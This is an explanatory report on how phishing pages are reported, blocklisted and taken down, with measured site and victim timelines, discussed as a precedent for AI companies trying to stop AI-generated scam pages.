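# Phishing blocklists and takedowns as a precedent for stopping AI-generated scam pages

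## How phishing pages are reported, blocked and removed

Phishing is fraud in which criminals pose as an organisation people trust, such as a bank or a parcel company, to obtain passwords, card numbers or other personal data. Large-scale phishing usually depends on a web page that imitates the organisation, called a phishing page, and on mass messages that lead people to it. Since the mid-2000s, browser makers, banks, hosting companies and police have fought these pages mainly with blocklists and takedowns. A blocklist (called a "blacklist" in older papers) is a list of known bad web addresses that a browser or mail filter checks before showing a page. A takedown is the removal of a page or its domain name by the company that hosts or registered it, usually on request.

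Blocklists and takedowns mostly take effect after a page is live and someone has noticed it. AI developers, the companies that train models and offer them through an app or programming interface, can encounter the problem earlier, because a criminal can ask a model to write the page. Whether two decades of blocklists and takedowns are a useful precedent for these companies depends a good deal on how the older system works and where it fails to catch pages.

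### One page, from set-up to removal

Suppose a criminal wants to phish the customers of Larkfield, an invented bank. He cannot program, so he buys a phishing kit, a package of ready-made files for setting up many phishing pages. On Monday evening he registers a domain name containing "larkfield", rents space on a server and unpacks the kit there. He could instead have broken into someone else's website and hidden the kit in one of its folders. Oest, Zhang and colleagues note in *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020) that kits often come with tools for such a break-in, which keeps the attacker's costs down. In an undated iQ Global interview, *10 minutes with Peter Cassidy, Co-Founder, Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG)*, Cassidy estimates that a quarter to a half of attacks use a domain registered for the purpose, depending on the region, and that most of the rest run on hacked servers and free web services.

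At nine on Tuesday, the criminal sends 40,000 emails telling people that Larkfield has locked their account. The emails link to a shortened address that forwards the browser to the phishing page. Blocklists match addresses, so he uses forwarding links that he can keep replacing without moving the page. Mail filters stop some of the emails. At 9:06 the first victim enters her password, and the page sends her to the real Larkfield site so that nothing looks wrong.

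At 9:40 a more suspicious customer forwards the email to the bank. The bank's fraud team opens the link, recognises the page as a copy of the bank's site and submits the address to Google and several shared databases. Google's software visits the page, classifies it as phishing and adds it to Google's blocklist. From 11:00, most browsers show a full-page red warning instead of the page. The bank also writes to the hosting company, which deletes the page on Wednesday afternoon. By then the criminal has collected the passwords and tried them on the real site.

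The times in this example are made up, and measured ones run from minutes to months. Oest and colleagues point out that the steps after victims begin to arrive need not happen in this order, since the criminal may spend the money before any warning appears or take the page offline himself. The first alarm can also come from the real organisation rather than a customer. Many phishing pages load logos or scripts directly from the organisation's servers, so its logs can reveal the page and sometimes include the criminal's visits while he is still testing it. A bank that watches those logs may find the page before the first email goes out.

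### Where the reports go

Anyone who finds a phishing page can report it to the company behind their browser's blocklist, through a button or a web form. Google has long had a form that takes only the page's address. In July 2019 it added a Chrome extension, Suspicious Site Reporter, which also sends a screenshot, the page's source code and the chain of redirects. Other organisations do not automatically receive reports sent to a browser company.

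Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, runs PhishTank, a free public database. According to PhishTank's *FAQ*, registered users submit suspect addresses, and other registered users inspect them and vote. An address counts as phishing only after more than one person has confirmed it, and the number of votes needed depends on the voters' history. Anyone may use the data, and Talos treats PhishTank's verdict as one of hundreds of sources when it decides what to block for its customers.

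PhishTank relies on fewer people than its crowdsourced model suggests. Moore and Clayton studied its records from 2007 in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (2008) and found that the two largest submitters were anti-phishing organisations feeding in their own unverified lists. Just 25 moderators had cast 74% of the 881,511 votes in their sample, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Big phish-hunters make small tank vulnerable*. These figures are old, but the pattern may have lasted. On PhishTank's front page in April 2026, 13 of the 15 latest submissions came from a single account, and all 13 were for pages imitating the same Polish marketplace. This is only one snapshot, but a database that relies on so few people will mostly contain the phishing pages those people come across.

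OpenPhish does not use voters. It describes its service as a fully automated system that analyses millions of addresses and publishes each phishing address within five minutes of detecting it. That figure excludes the time the page was up before OpenPhish detected it. Companies subscribe to the feed by the year, and anyone can send in addresses by email.

The oldest exchange of this sort belongs to the APWG, an industry association. Members sign a data-sharing agreement, then add to and read the database, which has run in some form since 2004. According to APWG's *eCrime eXchange (eCX)*, it receives hundreds of thousands of new records a month, which members can use immediately. Its readers include browser developers and security vendors. Each record has a confidence score, so members can decide whether to block an address automatically or have someone check it first. The public cannot read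 the exchange, but people can forward phishing emails to the APWG, whose members may examine them and add them as high-confidence records.

A company under attack normally uses several of these channels together. Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) did the same in *PhishTime*, which tested blocklists with decoys, harmless imitation phishing sites. They submitted each address to Google and the eCrime eXchange through automated interfaces, then emailed a sample phishing message to PhishTank, the security company Netcraft, the US government's computer emergency team and PayPal, whose brand the decoys imitated. They sent the emails because the blocklists in Microsoft's and Opera's browsers offered no interface for direct automated reports, so the researchers relied on the other recipients to pass reports on. A report can thus reach a browser through intermediaries, and outsiders can't easily see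 how long each step takes. The APWG has been developing a programme to measure one step, the lag between an entry in its exchange and the moment browser blocklists begin to block the address, "if at all".

### Finding an address and judging it

*PhishTime* separates discovery from detection. Discovery is learning that a suspicious address exists, whether from a report or from monitoring spam, web traffic and server configurations. Detection is correctly judging whether that address is a phishing site. In its early years, PhishTank was good at discovery but slow at detection. Over four weeks in the summer of 2007 it found 8,296 phishing sites, close to the 8,730 on a commercial company's list. But Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company verified a site on average eight seconds after identifying it, while PhishTank's users took about 16 hours.

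Criminals make phishing pages harder to detect through cloaking, which shows a harmless page to security scanners and the phishing page to victims. The phishing site's software sorts visitors by clues such as network address, location or device type. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest and colleagues describe cloaking as the norm in modern phishing.

If a phishing site shows a blocklist's scanner an error message, a report containing only the site's address can easily be wasted, because the scanner files the address as harmless. This is why there is interest in reports that include evidence. Spamhaus, which also collects reports of malicious addresses, asks people to add links to screenshots, partly to speed up confirmation and partly to prevent false positives (legitimate pages wrongly treated as malicious). Browser blocklists have to be especially careful about false positives because they are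 on by default, so a mistaken entry would show a warning to most of a lawful site's visitors.

Oest and colleagues use two measures of detection. Coverage is the share of the addresses discovered by a blocklist that it lists at any point while they still host phishing content. Speed is the delay between discovery and listing. Outsiders cannot observe when a blocklist discovers an address, so in their experiments they measure speed from their own report and compute coverage over all the decoys in a batch during the seven days it stays up. This substitution is reasonable because, in most of the experiments, they report every decoy to many places at once. Other researchers measure from different moments and over different sets of pages, which can change the figures a great deal.

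A blocklist's coverage depends on whether it is measured against discovered pages or all live pages. Suppose 1,000 phishing pages are live in a given week, and a blocklist's operator discovers 600 of them and lists 480 before they go offline. The blocklist covers 80% of discovered pages but 48% of all live pages. Of the 520 pages it missed, the operator misjudged or was too slow to list 120 and never discovered the other 400, so a better classifier would do little about most of the missed pages. Measured delay similarly depends on the starting point, since a page listed one hour after the first report may have been listed five hours after the first victim.

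### From the list to the browser

The most widely used blocklist is Google Safe Browsing. According to *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* (Ackerman and Li, 2025), it launched in 2005, and Chrome, many other popular browsers, Gmail and Android use it. Those other browsers include Safari and Firefox. Microsoft Edge uses Microsoft's own SmartScreen, and Opera relies on suppliers it does not name. According to *PhishTime*, Safe Browsing protected about 80% of desktop users and 92% of mobile users in December 2019, so for most people on the web, Google alone decided whether a warning appeared.

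For years, Chrome by default kept a copy of the list on the user's device and refreshed it every 30 to 60 minutes. Google still offers this setup and describes it in *Local List Mode*. The copy holds the beginning of each listed address's hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the address. When the user follows a link, the browser computes the new address's hash and compares it with the stored ones. It contacts Google's server only if it finds a match, to confirm that the whole hash agrees. If an address is missing from the stored copy, the page opens, even if Google listed it ten minutes ago.

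Real-time checking removes that wait. It came first to Enhanced Protection, a Chrome setting that users have been able to turn on since 2020 and that sends Google more data. On 14 March 2024, in Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024), the company announced it for Standard protection, the default. The check works roughly like this:

1. Chrome computes fingerprints for the address and for shortened forms of it, such as the site's name alone, and compares them with a stored list of sites that Google considers probably harmless.
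2. If one of them matches, Chrome makes do with the older check against its stored blocklist.
3. If none matches, Chrome cuts each 32-byte fingerprint down to its first 4 bytes, encrypts these and sends them through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay strips out the user's network address.
4. Google's server returns every full fingerprint on its current blocklist that begins with those 4 bytes.
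5. Chrome compares the returned fingerprints with its own and shows a warning if one is identical.

Fastly therefore sees who is sending a request but not which page it concerns, and Google receives only part of a fingerprint, without the sender's identity. Google's *Overview* of the current version of Safe Browsing describes the change as a move from allowing by default to checking by default. Under the procedure in Google's *Real Time Mode*, the browser goes back to the stored list when the request fails. It also uses that list in step 2, when Google counts a site as probably harmless. If a criminal hacks such a site and plants a page there, visitors are protected only by a list that may be out of date.

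Google's *Migration From V4* attributes 25–30% of missed phishing protection to stale lists. MacRumors' *Google Chrome Gains Real-Time URL Protection on Mac and iOS* (2024) reported that Google expected to block 25% more phishing attempts after switching to real-time checks. If both figures describe the same traffic, and real-time checks eliminate all of the staleness, then about a quarter of the misses equals a quarter of the blocks, so the old system must have missed nearly as many attempts as it stopped. Google did not state this, and it is a rough estimate from the company's own numbers. The remaining 70–75% of misses had other causes, and a fresher list does not help with a page that Google has not discovered or has misjudged.

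Google's Enhanced Protection mode addresses part of that remainder by using machine learning to assess pages that are not yet on any list, for instance because they are very new or cloaked. Since October 2026, users of this mode still see the red screen for known malicious pages but get a milder "suspicious" notice for pages that only resemble them. *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google has not published the threshold between the two or said how a site's owner could contest a mistake. Google also moved a scam check based on its Gemini model from the user's device to its own servers. *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model reads the page's text for the brand it presents and its apparent purpose, and that Safe Browsing combines the result with signals such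 as the domain's reputation. The named targets are fake technical support, fake antivirus and fake browser updates, which do not obviously include copied bank logins.

Google says that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer than Standard protection. According to Pogorelec, this figure comes from comparing the average number of warnings that users of each mode see. It does not measure the share of phishing pages that either mode catches, and more false alarms in Enhanced Protection would also raise it.

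### Who can remove what

A browser warning doesn't remove the phishing page. People whose browsers use another blocklist can still open it, and so can anyone who clicks past the warning. To remove the page, someone has to persuade a company or person who controls some part of it to take it down.

The hosting company can delete the files or suspend the customer's account, but the criminal keeps the domain name and can point it at a new server within the hour. A registrar, the company that registers domain names for customers, can suspend the name. The address then stops working, but the files stay on the server. The registry, which sits above the registrars and runs a whole ending such as .com, can suspend any name under that ending. The invented Larkfield page uses a domain bought for fraud and rented server space, so the bank should write to both the host and the registrar.

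When a criminal plants a phishing page in a folder on a bakery's hacked website, suspending the domain also takes the bakery offline. The bakery's owner, or the host acting for her, can instead delete the folder, but must also close the security hole or the criminal can put the page back. Blocklists, too, must list the planted page without blocking the rest of the site. Oest and colleagues mention phishing kits that exploit this by generating many sub-folders on one domain, each of which needs its own entry. On a free web service, the provider usually owns the domain and runs the server, so a request to remove a single page has to go to the provider.

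Whoever receives a takedown request will want proof. URLAbuse's *topDNS presentation*, which uses data up to 2025, describes the usual route for a domain: a blocklist feed supplies the address, a security company gathers evidence and sends a report, and the registry or registrar checks the evidence and then acts or rejects the report. Cloaking also hinders this check, since an employee who opens the link and sees an error message has little reason to suspend a paying customer. Each party's legal obligations vary by country.

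### Where an AI company can act

The Larkfield criminal bought a kit, but he could have asked an AI model to write the page or used an AI site builder, which turns a written request into a website and usually hosts it. The company providing the model or site builder would then have up to five chances to act. Most of those chances disappear with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it without the developer seeing how they use it.

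| Point of action | What it takes | With an open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | The model, or a filter in front of it, judges the request before writing anything | In part: the developer can train in refusals before release, but users can train them out again |
| Scan the output | Software inspects the generated page, for example for a bank's logo above a password box | Only if the user chooses to install a scanner |
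| Close the account | The company can tie requests to a customer | No: the developer has no account to close |
| Remove a hosted page | The company hosts the page | No: only the ordinary host, registrar or registry can |
| Pass on what it learned | The company has noticed the abuse and knows whom to tell, such as the bank, a blocklist or another AI company | No: the developer has seen nothing |

Some companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them. These companies see their customers' requests and manage their accounts, so they have most of the same options for dealing with those customers as the developer of a closed model.

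An AI site builder that hosts its customers' pages is best placed to stop scam pages, because it has the request, the code and the live page, and outsiders can send it takedown requests as they would to any host. A developer whose model only returns code can't see the page once the customer copies that code elsewhere. Until then, it has the code, including any part that would later hide the page from scanners, which a blocklist's scanner often lacks.

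A company that runs its own model therefore has little trouble with discovery, since every request passes through its servers. Detection is harder because a request for a copy of a bank's login page may come from a criminal or from a firm preparing a phishing drill for its staff, and the company has to tell them apart before there is a victim, a lure message or an address to look up. A criminal can also ask for a plain login form and add the logo himself. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer cannot see the requests, and the page is discovered after the emails have gone out, as Larkfield's was.

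## How long phishing sites stay online

The harm a phishing page does depends partly on how long it stays online, so page lifetimes give a rough idea of how much harm an AI company could prevent by blocking a page before it goes live. Published figures for a typical lifetime range from 33 minutes to more than a week, largely because researchers and takedown companies use different start and end points to measure it.

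### Checking each site twice an hour

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, followed sites reported to PhishTank over eight weeks from February to April 2007. PhishTank kept no exact record of when a site disappeared, and its software often missed a removal if the host had replaced the phishing page with a generic advertising page. Moore and Clayton built their own monitor, which fetched every page twice an hour and compared its fingerprint with that of the first copy. Phishing pages in 2007 did not change from visit to visit, so any difference meant that the page had gone. If a server failed to answer, the monitor kept trying for at least 48 hours.

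Moore and Clayton measured how long 1,695 phishing sites stayed online after PhishTank received a report of them, excluding the sites of one large gang, which they analysed separately. The mean was 62 hours and the median was 20. Within a day of the report 57% had disappeared, but 28% lasted more than two days, and one stayed online for over 17 weeks.

These figures don't count the time a site was online before it was reported, so they understate lifetimes. They also exclude sites that were already dead when the monitor first visited, because Moore and Clayton could not tell whether those links had ever led to a phishing page. Excluding those sites leaves out the fastest takedowns, which makes lifetimes look longer.

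### The few sites that last for weeks

The mean lifetime is three times the median because a small number of sites stayed up for a very long time. Moore and Clayton found that the lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. They suggest this shape arises because a takedown depends on several independent conditions, including whether someone detects the site, whether the host has dealt with phishing before, and whether the bank knows the police in that country.

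In a lognormal distribution with a mean of 62 hours and a median of 20, about 8% of sites are still up a week after the report. The mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, so σ is √(2 × ln 3.1), or about 1.5. The natural logarithm of 168 hours, or one week, is 5.12. That is about 1.4 standard deviations above the logarithm of the median, 3.00, and roughly 8% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Moore and Clayton fitted a lognormal curve to their full data and got a σ of 1.47, which gives 7.5%.

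On Moore and Clayton's fitted curve, that 7.5% of sites accounts for about half of all the hours that phishing sites spent online. The sites that went offline within a day, more than half of the total, account for about 9%. Moore and Clayton don't report these shares, but the shares follow from their curve. A takedown team trying to cut total time online would do better to focus on the long-lived sites than to remove the short-lived ones faster.

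Moore and Clayton also tried to estimate how many victims each site had. Many hacked servers ran Webalizer, a program that publishes visitor statistics, and their owners had left the results public. Only 20 sites had usable daily figures. On average, 21 people reached the page thanking them for submitting their details on the day the site was reported, and another 15 did so the next day. But about half of the 414 responses that criminals had left readable on their own sites were obvious fakes, with addresses such as "123 Do you think I am Stupid Street". Halving the visitor numbers gives about 18 victims for a site removed within a day of the report, and Moore and Clayton add 8 for each further day.

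If a phishing site has 18 victims in its first 24 hours and 8 in every 24 hours after that, a site that lasts 62 hours has 18 + 8 × (62 − 24)/24, or about 31 victims. Removing it at 24 hours, 38 hours earlier, would spare about 13 of them. The estimate has only a total for the first day, so it can't be used to calculate how many people a takedown after two hours would spare.

The average is based on only twenty sites and leaves out one with incomplete data that drew over 500 responses in a single day. Moore and Clayton nevertheless estimated losses of about $160 million by multiplying 30 victims per site by 9,347 bank phishing sites a year and by $572 per victim, a figure from the research company Gartner. They describe the inputs as "rather fuzzy estimates". Their evidence that even slow takedowns help is stronger. A fake PayPal page on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority kept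 collecting responses for a month and a half, so removing it even in the fourth week would have protected someone.

### Rock-phish and fast-flux

Moore and Clayton analysed the rock-phish gang separately, which was named after a folder in its early web addresses. The gang accounted for 52.6% of PhishTank reports in the period. Those 18,680 reports covered only 421 domains, because the gang put a different web address in each email to get past filters and blocklists.

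An ordinary phishing page was stored on one machine, and deleting it there took it offline. The rock-phish gang instead kept up to 20 fake bank sites at a time on a hidden server. It broke into other computers and installed proxies, programs that passed visitors' requests on to that server. The gang then bought domains with short, meaningless names and pointed them at the proxies. When an internet provider disconnected one of these machines, the gang pointed its domains at another, and all the fake bank sites stayed online.

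As a result, the domains lasted for a mean of 95 hours and a median of 55, although half of the machines went down within 26 hours. New machines appeared at about the rate that old ones disappeared, so Moore and Clayton suspect that the gang had automated the replacement. Defenders could have closed the sites by suspending the domains, but a name like "lof80.info" didn't imitate a bank's, so registrars had to take an outsider's word that it was fraudulent. Moore and Clayton also found almost no correlation between the number of domains and the number of machines that defenders removed on a given day, so registrars and internet providers were probably not coordinating.

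In early 2007 the gang began to use fast-flux, a system in which each domain points to five hacked machines for a short time and then switches to another five. Moore and Clayton counted 4,287 machine addresses behind 72 domains. Taking down individual machines became practically useless. The fast-flux domains lasted a mean of 196 hours and a median of 111, though these figures come from a small sample of 57 domains.

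The same network hosted 15 sites that recruited money mules, who pass on stolen money for a commission. These sites stayed up for a mean of 463 hours. They had the same technical protection as the phishing sites, so they probably lasted longer because people made less effort to get them removed.

Criminals can now hide a server without breaking into anything. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists Cloudflare as the top host of phishing sites, with 34%. Its proxy service stands between visitors and a customer's real server, much as hacked machines did for rock-phish. Unlike a hacked machine, Cloudflare has an abuse department that can cut the customer off.

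### Differences between hosts and brands

Moore and Clayton also tracked five free hosting services from February to June 2007. The median lifetime of a phishing site ranged from 7 hours at Yahoo to 38 hours at by.ru. About half of Yahoo's phishing sites were gone before they appeared in PhishTank and so weren't counted, which means Yahoo was even faster than its median suggests. Phishing sites on the other four services mostly imitated eBay, while Yahoo's imitated many organisations, so eBay, rather than the hosts, may have caused some of the delay at those four.

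Phishing sites first appear in the data for the Italian service alice.it in April 2007. The service removed none until early May, then became much quicker. Registrars selling .hk and .cn names also became much quicker after their first month of rock-phish domains. Moore and Clayton conclude that criminals gain by moving to companies that have not dealt with phishing before, and that the rock-phish gang may have owed some of its success to this habit rather than to technical skill.

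Lifetimes also varied with the organisation criminals imitated. Fake sites of Capital One, NatWest and Flagstar Bank lasted around 12 hours on average, while those of Citibank, Egg, TCF Bank and eGold lasted more than four days. But a bank cannot choose where criminals host its imitations, and one long-lived site can skew the average for a bank with few fakes. Moore and Clayton could not confirm a popular theory among defenders that criminals launch sites just before the weekend so that they last longer.

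### Finding sites before anyone reports them

Studies that start from reports miss every site that nobody reported. *Catching Phishers By Their Bait* (Bijmans, Booij and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by searching public logs of new certificates. A site needs a certificate to offer an encrypted connection, which most phishing sites now do. Between September 2020 and January 2021, the researchers' software searched the logs for domain names that suggested fraud against Dutch bank customers. A crawler then visited each suspicious domain every hour for up to seven days and looked for files from 70 known phishing kits, which the researchers had collected mostly from Telegram channels.

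The crawler found 1,363 phishing domains. Uptime counts from when the crawler first saw each domain online, which could be before the criminal had sent any messages. The median domain stayed up for 24 hours, and the mean was 45 hours. These figures leave out 75 domains that lasted more than a week. Counting each of those at the minimum of 168 hours would raise the mean to about 52 hours but barely change the median.

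A typical domain came online three hours after its registration, had a working phishing kit an hour later and was offline about 40 hours after registration. The researchers received one phishing text message about a suspicious login to DigiD, the Dutch government's online identity service. The criminal had registered the domain in the link six hours earlier, and it was gone within a day.

Only 77 of the 1,363 domains appeared in the APWG's eCrime eXchange. A study that relied on the exchange would have missed 94% of the domains, though Dutch banks or Google may well have known about many of those. The crawler found 76 of the 77 before the exchange listed them, with a median lead of 11.3 hours.

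The crawler could detect that a site had gone offline but not whether the host or the phisher had removed it. Bijmans and colleagues found that most of the criminals used ordinary hosting companies, which cooperate with the police, rather than hosts known for ignoring them. They infer that the criminals did not need their sites to last. A site that disappears after 24 hours may still be a success if the phisher can collect enough passwords in an afternoon. A fall in site lifetimes over the years therefore does not necessarily mean that takedowns have become faster.

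Cloaking also makes lifetimes harder to measure. About 69% of the Dutch phishing domains showed the crawler a blank page, and the researchers recognised them only because the crawler could still request the kit's files directly. Moore and Clayton's monitor would have recorded a switch to a blank page as a takedown. If criminals can recognise a monitor and hide the phishing page from it, the lifetimes it reports may be too short.

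### Domain names that outlast the page

Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, studied 690,502 domains from the 39 months up to October 2024. They timed domain names rather than pages. One interval they measured was the time from a domain's registration to its first appearance on a blocklist, mainly the APWG's. The median was 16.3 days for domains they classed as registered for phishing and 86 days for those they classed as hacked.

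It is hard to infer much about speed from either number. The owner of a hacked site may have registered the name years before the break-in, and the delay includes those years. The classification is also rough. Lim and colleagues counted a domain as registered for phishing if it contained a brand name or a misspelling of one, contained no English words, or belonged to a batch of similar names bought together. They counted the rest as hacked. A bakery's hacked website could therefore be classified as registered for phishing because its name was Polish, and a single domain bought by a criminal would be classified as hacked if its name was made of ordinary English words. Among the Dutch domains with usable records, only 14% had been registered for more than a day before they came online, so a typical wait of 16 days does not apply to every kind of phishing.

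The other measure is the time from a domain's blocklist entry to its last appearance in the zone file, the registry's list of active names under a given ending. The mean was 11.5 days. A zone file shows only that the name still exists, so the host may have deleted the page within an hour, although Lim and colleagues describe the phishing domains as accessible throughout this period. A surviving name still matters because the criminal can reuse it.

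Lim and colleagues found that domains imitating the US Postal Service reached a blocklist a median of 1.4 days after registration, compared with 440 days for those imitating Microsoft. Part of the gap is due to the age of the hacked sites, which made up nearly half of the Microsoft domains but a tenth of the postal ones. They also report that most other blocklists trailed the APWG's by a median of two to four days. However, they had collected the APWG's list since July 2021 and the others only since May 2024, so a domain that another list had carried since 2022 would look like a late entry.

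The study by Lim and colleagues doesn't make clear how common fast-flux still is. They report in one place that 64% of domains changed their address records frequently, in another that 21% changed them at all, and in a third that fewer than 5% of the domains registered for phishing did.

### Takedowns within the hour

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has worked with Netcraft since 2016 to remove malicious sites. Professional Security reported that sites imitating government bodies stayed online for ten hours, down from 42. According to Graham Cluley's *One year later, the UK’s Active Cyber Defence is seeing good results*, 65.8% of such sites were down within 24 hours in 2017, compared with 39% before.

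The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* reports that the median availability of phishing addresses hosted in the UK, across all imitated brands, fell from ten hours in 2021 to seven in 2022. The median for fake shops fell from 1,113 hours to 414, or about 17 days. The chapter on takedowns does not define when availability begins. The agency also states that malicious addresses reported by the public were offline within six hours on average. Netcraft had already found most of these by other means, so work on removing them may have begun before the public reported them.

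The UK's share of the world's phishing sites dropped from 5.3% in June 2016 to 1.7% in December 2022. The NCSC does not credit the drop directly to its takedowns. Even if the takedowns caused it, some criminals probably moved to hosts in other countries.

The newest figures come from Netcraft, a company that carries out takedowns. Its *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) reports 1.2 million takedowns with the NCSC over the past year, covering all kinds of malicious sites, with more than half of the phishing addresses gone within an hour. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* gives its median takedown time for phishing as 33 minutes. Netcraft doesn't state when the timing starts for either figure. Its *The Ultimate Guide to Domain Takedown Services in 2026* recommends, among other measures, the time from when someone detects or confirms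 a malicious page to when it first becomes unavailable in any channel or region. Netcraft warns that this measure "can look fast". A page that has stopped loading in London may still load in Leeds through another provider, or come back the next morning.

The Larkfield page from the earlier example shows how much a phishing page's measured lifetime depends on when counting starts. Suppose the criminal put the page online at 20:00 on Monday, PhishTank received a report at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the host deleted the page at 15:00 on Wednesday. Bijmans and colleagues would record a lifetime of 43 hours, while Moore and Clayton would record 29 hours. A takedown company that confirmed the page at 14:27 on Wednesday could truthfully advertise a takedown time of 33 minutes.

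| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton, ordinary sites, 2007 | PhishTank receives the report | The page changes or disappears | Median 20 hours, mean 62 |
| Bijmans and colleagues, Dutch phishing domains, 2020–21 | The crawler first finds the domain online | The domain goes offline | Median 24 hours, mean 45 |
| Lim and colleagues, domains classed as registered for phishing, 2021–24 | Registration | First blocklist entry | Median 16.3 days |
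| Lim and colleagues, all phishing domains, 2021–24 | Blocklist entry | The name leaves the zone file | Mean 11.5 days |
| NCSC, phishing hosted in the UK, 2022 | Not defined | Not defined | Median 7 hours |
| Netcraft, takedowns with the NCSC, 2025–26 | Not stated | Removal | More than half within 1 hour |

Takedowns have very likely become faster since 2007, at least for the organisations that pay for them. The table cannot show how much faster, because no two rows measure the same interval on the same kind of site.

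### How many sites there are to remove

Takedown teams also face many more sites than they used to. *Phishing Landscape 2025*, an annual study by the consulting firm Interisle, counted nearly two million phishing attacks between May 2024 and April 2025, over 180% more than in 2021. The APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* counted many more attacks but showed a flatter trend, with 3.76 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Organisations draw on different reports and group addresses into attacks in different ways. The APWG, for instance, counts a site once even if criminals advertise it through thousands of customised links.

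Two counts of reported phishing rose in 2026. APWG recorded 1,069,681 attacks from April to June, including 425,808 in June, the most in any month since April 2023. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) shows 1,450,117 attacks from May to July, up 41% from the previous quarter. Of the domains involved, 81% were registered for phishing. Better reporting would also raise these counts. However, APWG notes that some email systems now stop people from forwarding phishing emails to it, which lowers its count.

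The number of phishing sites online at any moment is roughly the number that appear each day multiplied by their mean lifetime in days. The APWG's figure for the second quarter of 2026 comes to about 11,750 new sites a day. If these last as long as the Dutch sites, which had a mean lifetime of 45 hours, about 22,000 are online at once. If the number of new sites rises by 180%, as it did in Interisle's count, the mean lifetime has to fall by almost two thirds to keep the number online steady.

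On Moore and Clayton's curve, if the half of phishing sites that come down fastest were removed the instant someone reported them, the number online would fall by only about 7%. The number of victims would fall by more, possibly by almost 30%, because each of those sites now gets a first day's worth of victims. Moore and Clayton estimate 18 victims for such a site and 31 for the average one.

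## When victims arrive and when warnings appear

A phishing page that stays online for 43 hours may get most of its victims in the first ten. Researchers need to know when people visit to judge how much harm a warning or takedown prevents, but they can't easily see visits to the criminal's server. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest and colleagues got around this by using data from the company that the criminals were imitating.

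### Counting victims from a company's logs

When a phishing page loads files from the real company's servers, or sends the victim on to the real site, the browser's request usually includes the address of the phishing page. Oest and colleagues, some of whom worked at PayPal and Google, studied a year of these requests, from October 2018 to September 2019, at a large financial company they do not name. They processed the requests in five steps:

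1. They recorded the time of each request, the visitor's network address and browser, and the page that caused the request.
2. They discarded requests that came from the company's own pages or from approved partners.
3. They compared the remaining page addresses with phishing addresses on the APWG's list or the company's own. A match on the site's name was enough, so they also picked up pages on a known phishing site that nobody had reported.
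4. They removed false matches and labelled the visits of security scanners, to keep them out of the victim counts.
5. If the visitor's browser still held a cookie from the real site, the company could link the visit to a customer's account and check whether fraud followed.

The two lists together held at most 89,554 of the 404,628 phishing addresses in the data, so more than three quarters were on neither. Some phishing sites create a separate address for each visitor, which explains part of the difference.

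Oest and colleagues' breakdown of their data shows 4.8 million requests by identifiable customers, though they describe this figure as the number of victims. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so there were probably two million or fewer separate visits. Another 10.8 million requests came from visitors without a cookie, many of whom were presumably victims too.

### From the first victim to the last

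The invented Larkfield page had its first victim at 9:06 on a Tuesday. The right-hand column below shows how that attack would have run if it had followed the averages Oest and colleagues measured.

| Event | Average time from first victim | Larkfield example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than a victim, probably the criminal, opens the page | 58 minutes before | 08:08 Tuesday |
| First victim visits | 0 | 09:06 Tuesday |
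| The address enters the APWG's or the company's list | 8 hours 44 minutes | 17:50 Tuesday |
| Browser warnings reach their full effect | About 16 hours | About 01:00 Wednesday |
| Last victim visits | 21 hours 10 minutes | 06:16 Wednesday |

In this version of the attack, the host would have protected nobody by deleting the page on Wednesday afternoon. Real attacks vary widely around these averages, and some keep drawing victims for much longer.

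About 62% of victims visited a phishing page before either blocklist had its address, and 37.73% visited afterwards. (The paper gives the earlier share as 62.73%, but the two shares would then add up to more than 100%. The paper also gives 62.73% as the share of visits from mobile devices, so the figure is probably a slip for 62.27%.) Even if every browser had shown a warning as soon as an address was listed, and every user had obeyed it, warnings would have stopped less than two fifths of the visits.

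Browser warnings worked well once they appeared. Oest and colleagues looked at customers whose accounts criminals later used, and calculated the share who had a browser with built-in warnings. That share fell to 72% of its pre-blocklisting level one hour after blocklisting, and to 44% after two hours. It kept falling until the seventh hour and then stayed below about 10% of that level. Samsung's browser, which had no phishing warnings as far as the researchers knew, accounted for 8% of customers' visits.

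Chrome's later switch to real-time checks should make warnings appear sooner after Google lists an address, but it doesn't shorten the almost nine hours before anyone lists that address.

Reports from the public come too late to close that gap. Oest and colleagues took 21,244 phishing emails that people had forwarded to the company and matched them to pages in their data. On average, 9.6 hours passed between the first email of a campaign and the first report. Only 4% of the emails contained the address of the final phishing page. The rest used links that redirected to it, so whoever received the report had to follow the link to find the page. Deleting or blocking the page still helps people who read their email late. From about a day after listing, visits outpaced new emails again, which suggests that people were clicking on links in old messages.

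The criminals' test visits give the company an earlier sign. Oest and colleagues infer from the locations of the first visitors that many were criminals testing their pages. Morocco and Indonesia together accounted for 17% of first visits by unidentified people, but neither was among the top 15 countries for identified customers. A company that recognised a test visit would have about an hour to act before the first victim arrived, although the researchers did not try to block pages this way.

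The company also has some time to protect customers after they visit a phishing page. Of the identified customers who opened one, 7.42% later had a fraudulent transaction on their account. The average delay was 5.2 days, though the fastest criminals took less than an hour. For 64% of these customers, the stolen login also appeared in a public collection of passwords, after an average of 6.9 days. The company used the logs to secure tens of thousands of accounts, which helps even when warnings and takedowns come too late.

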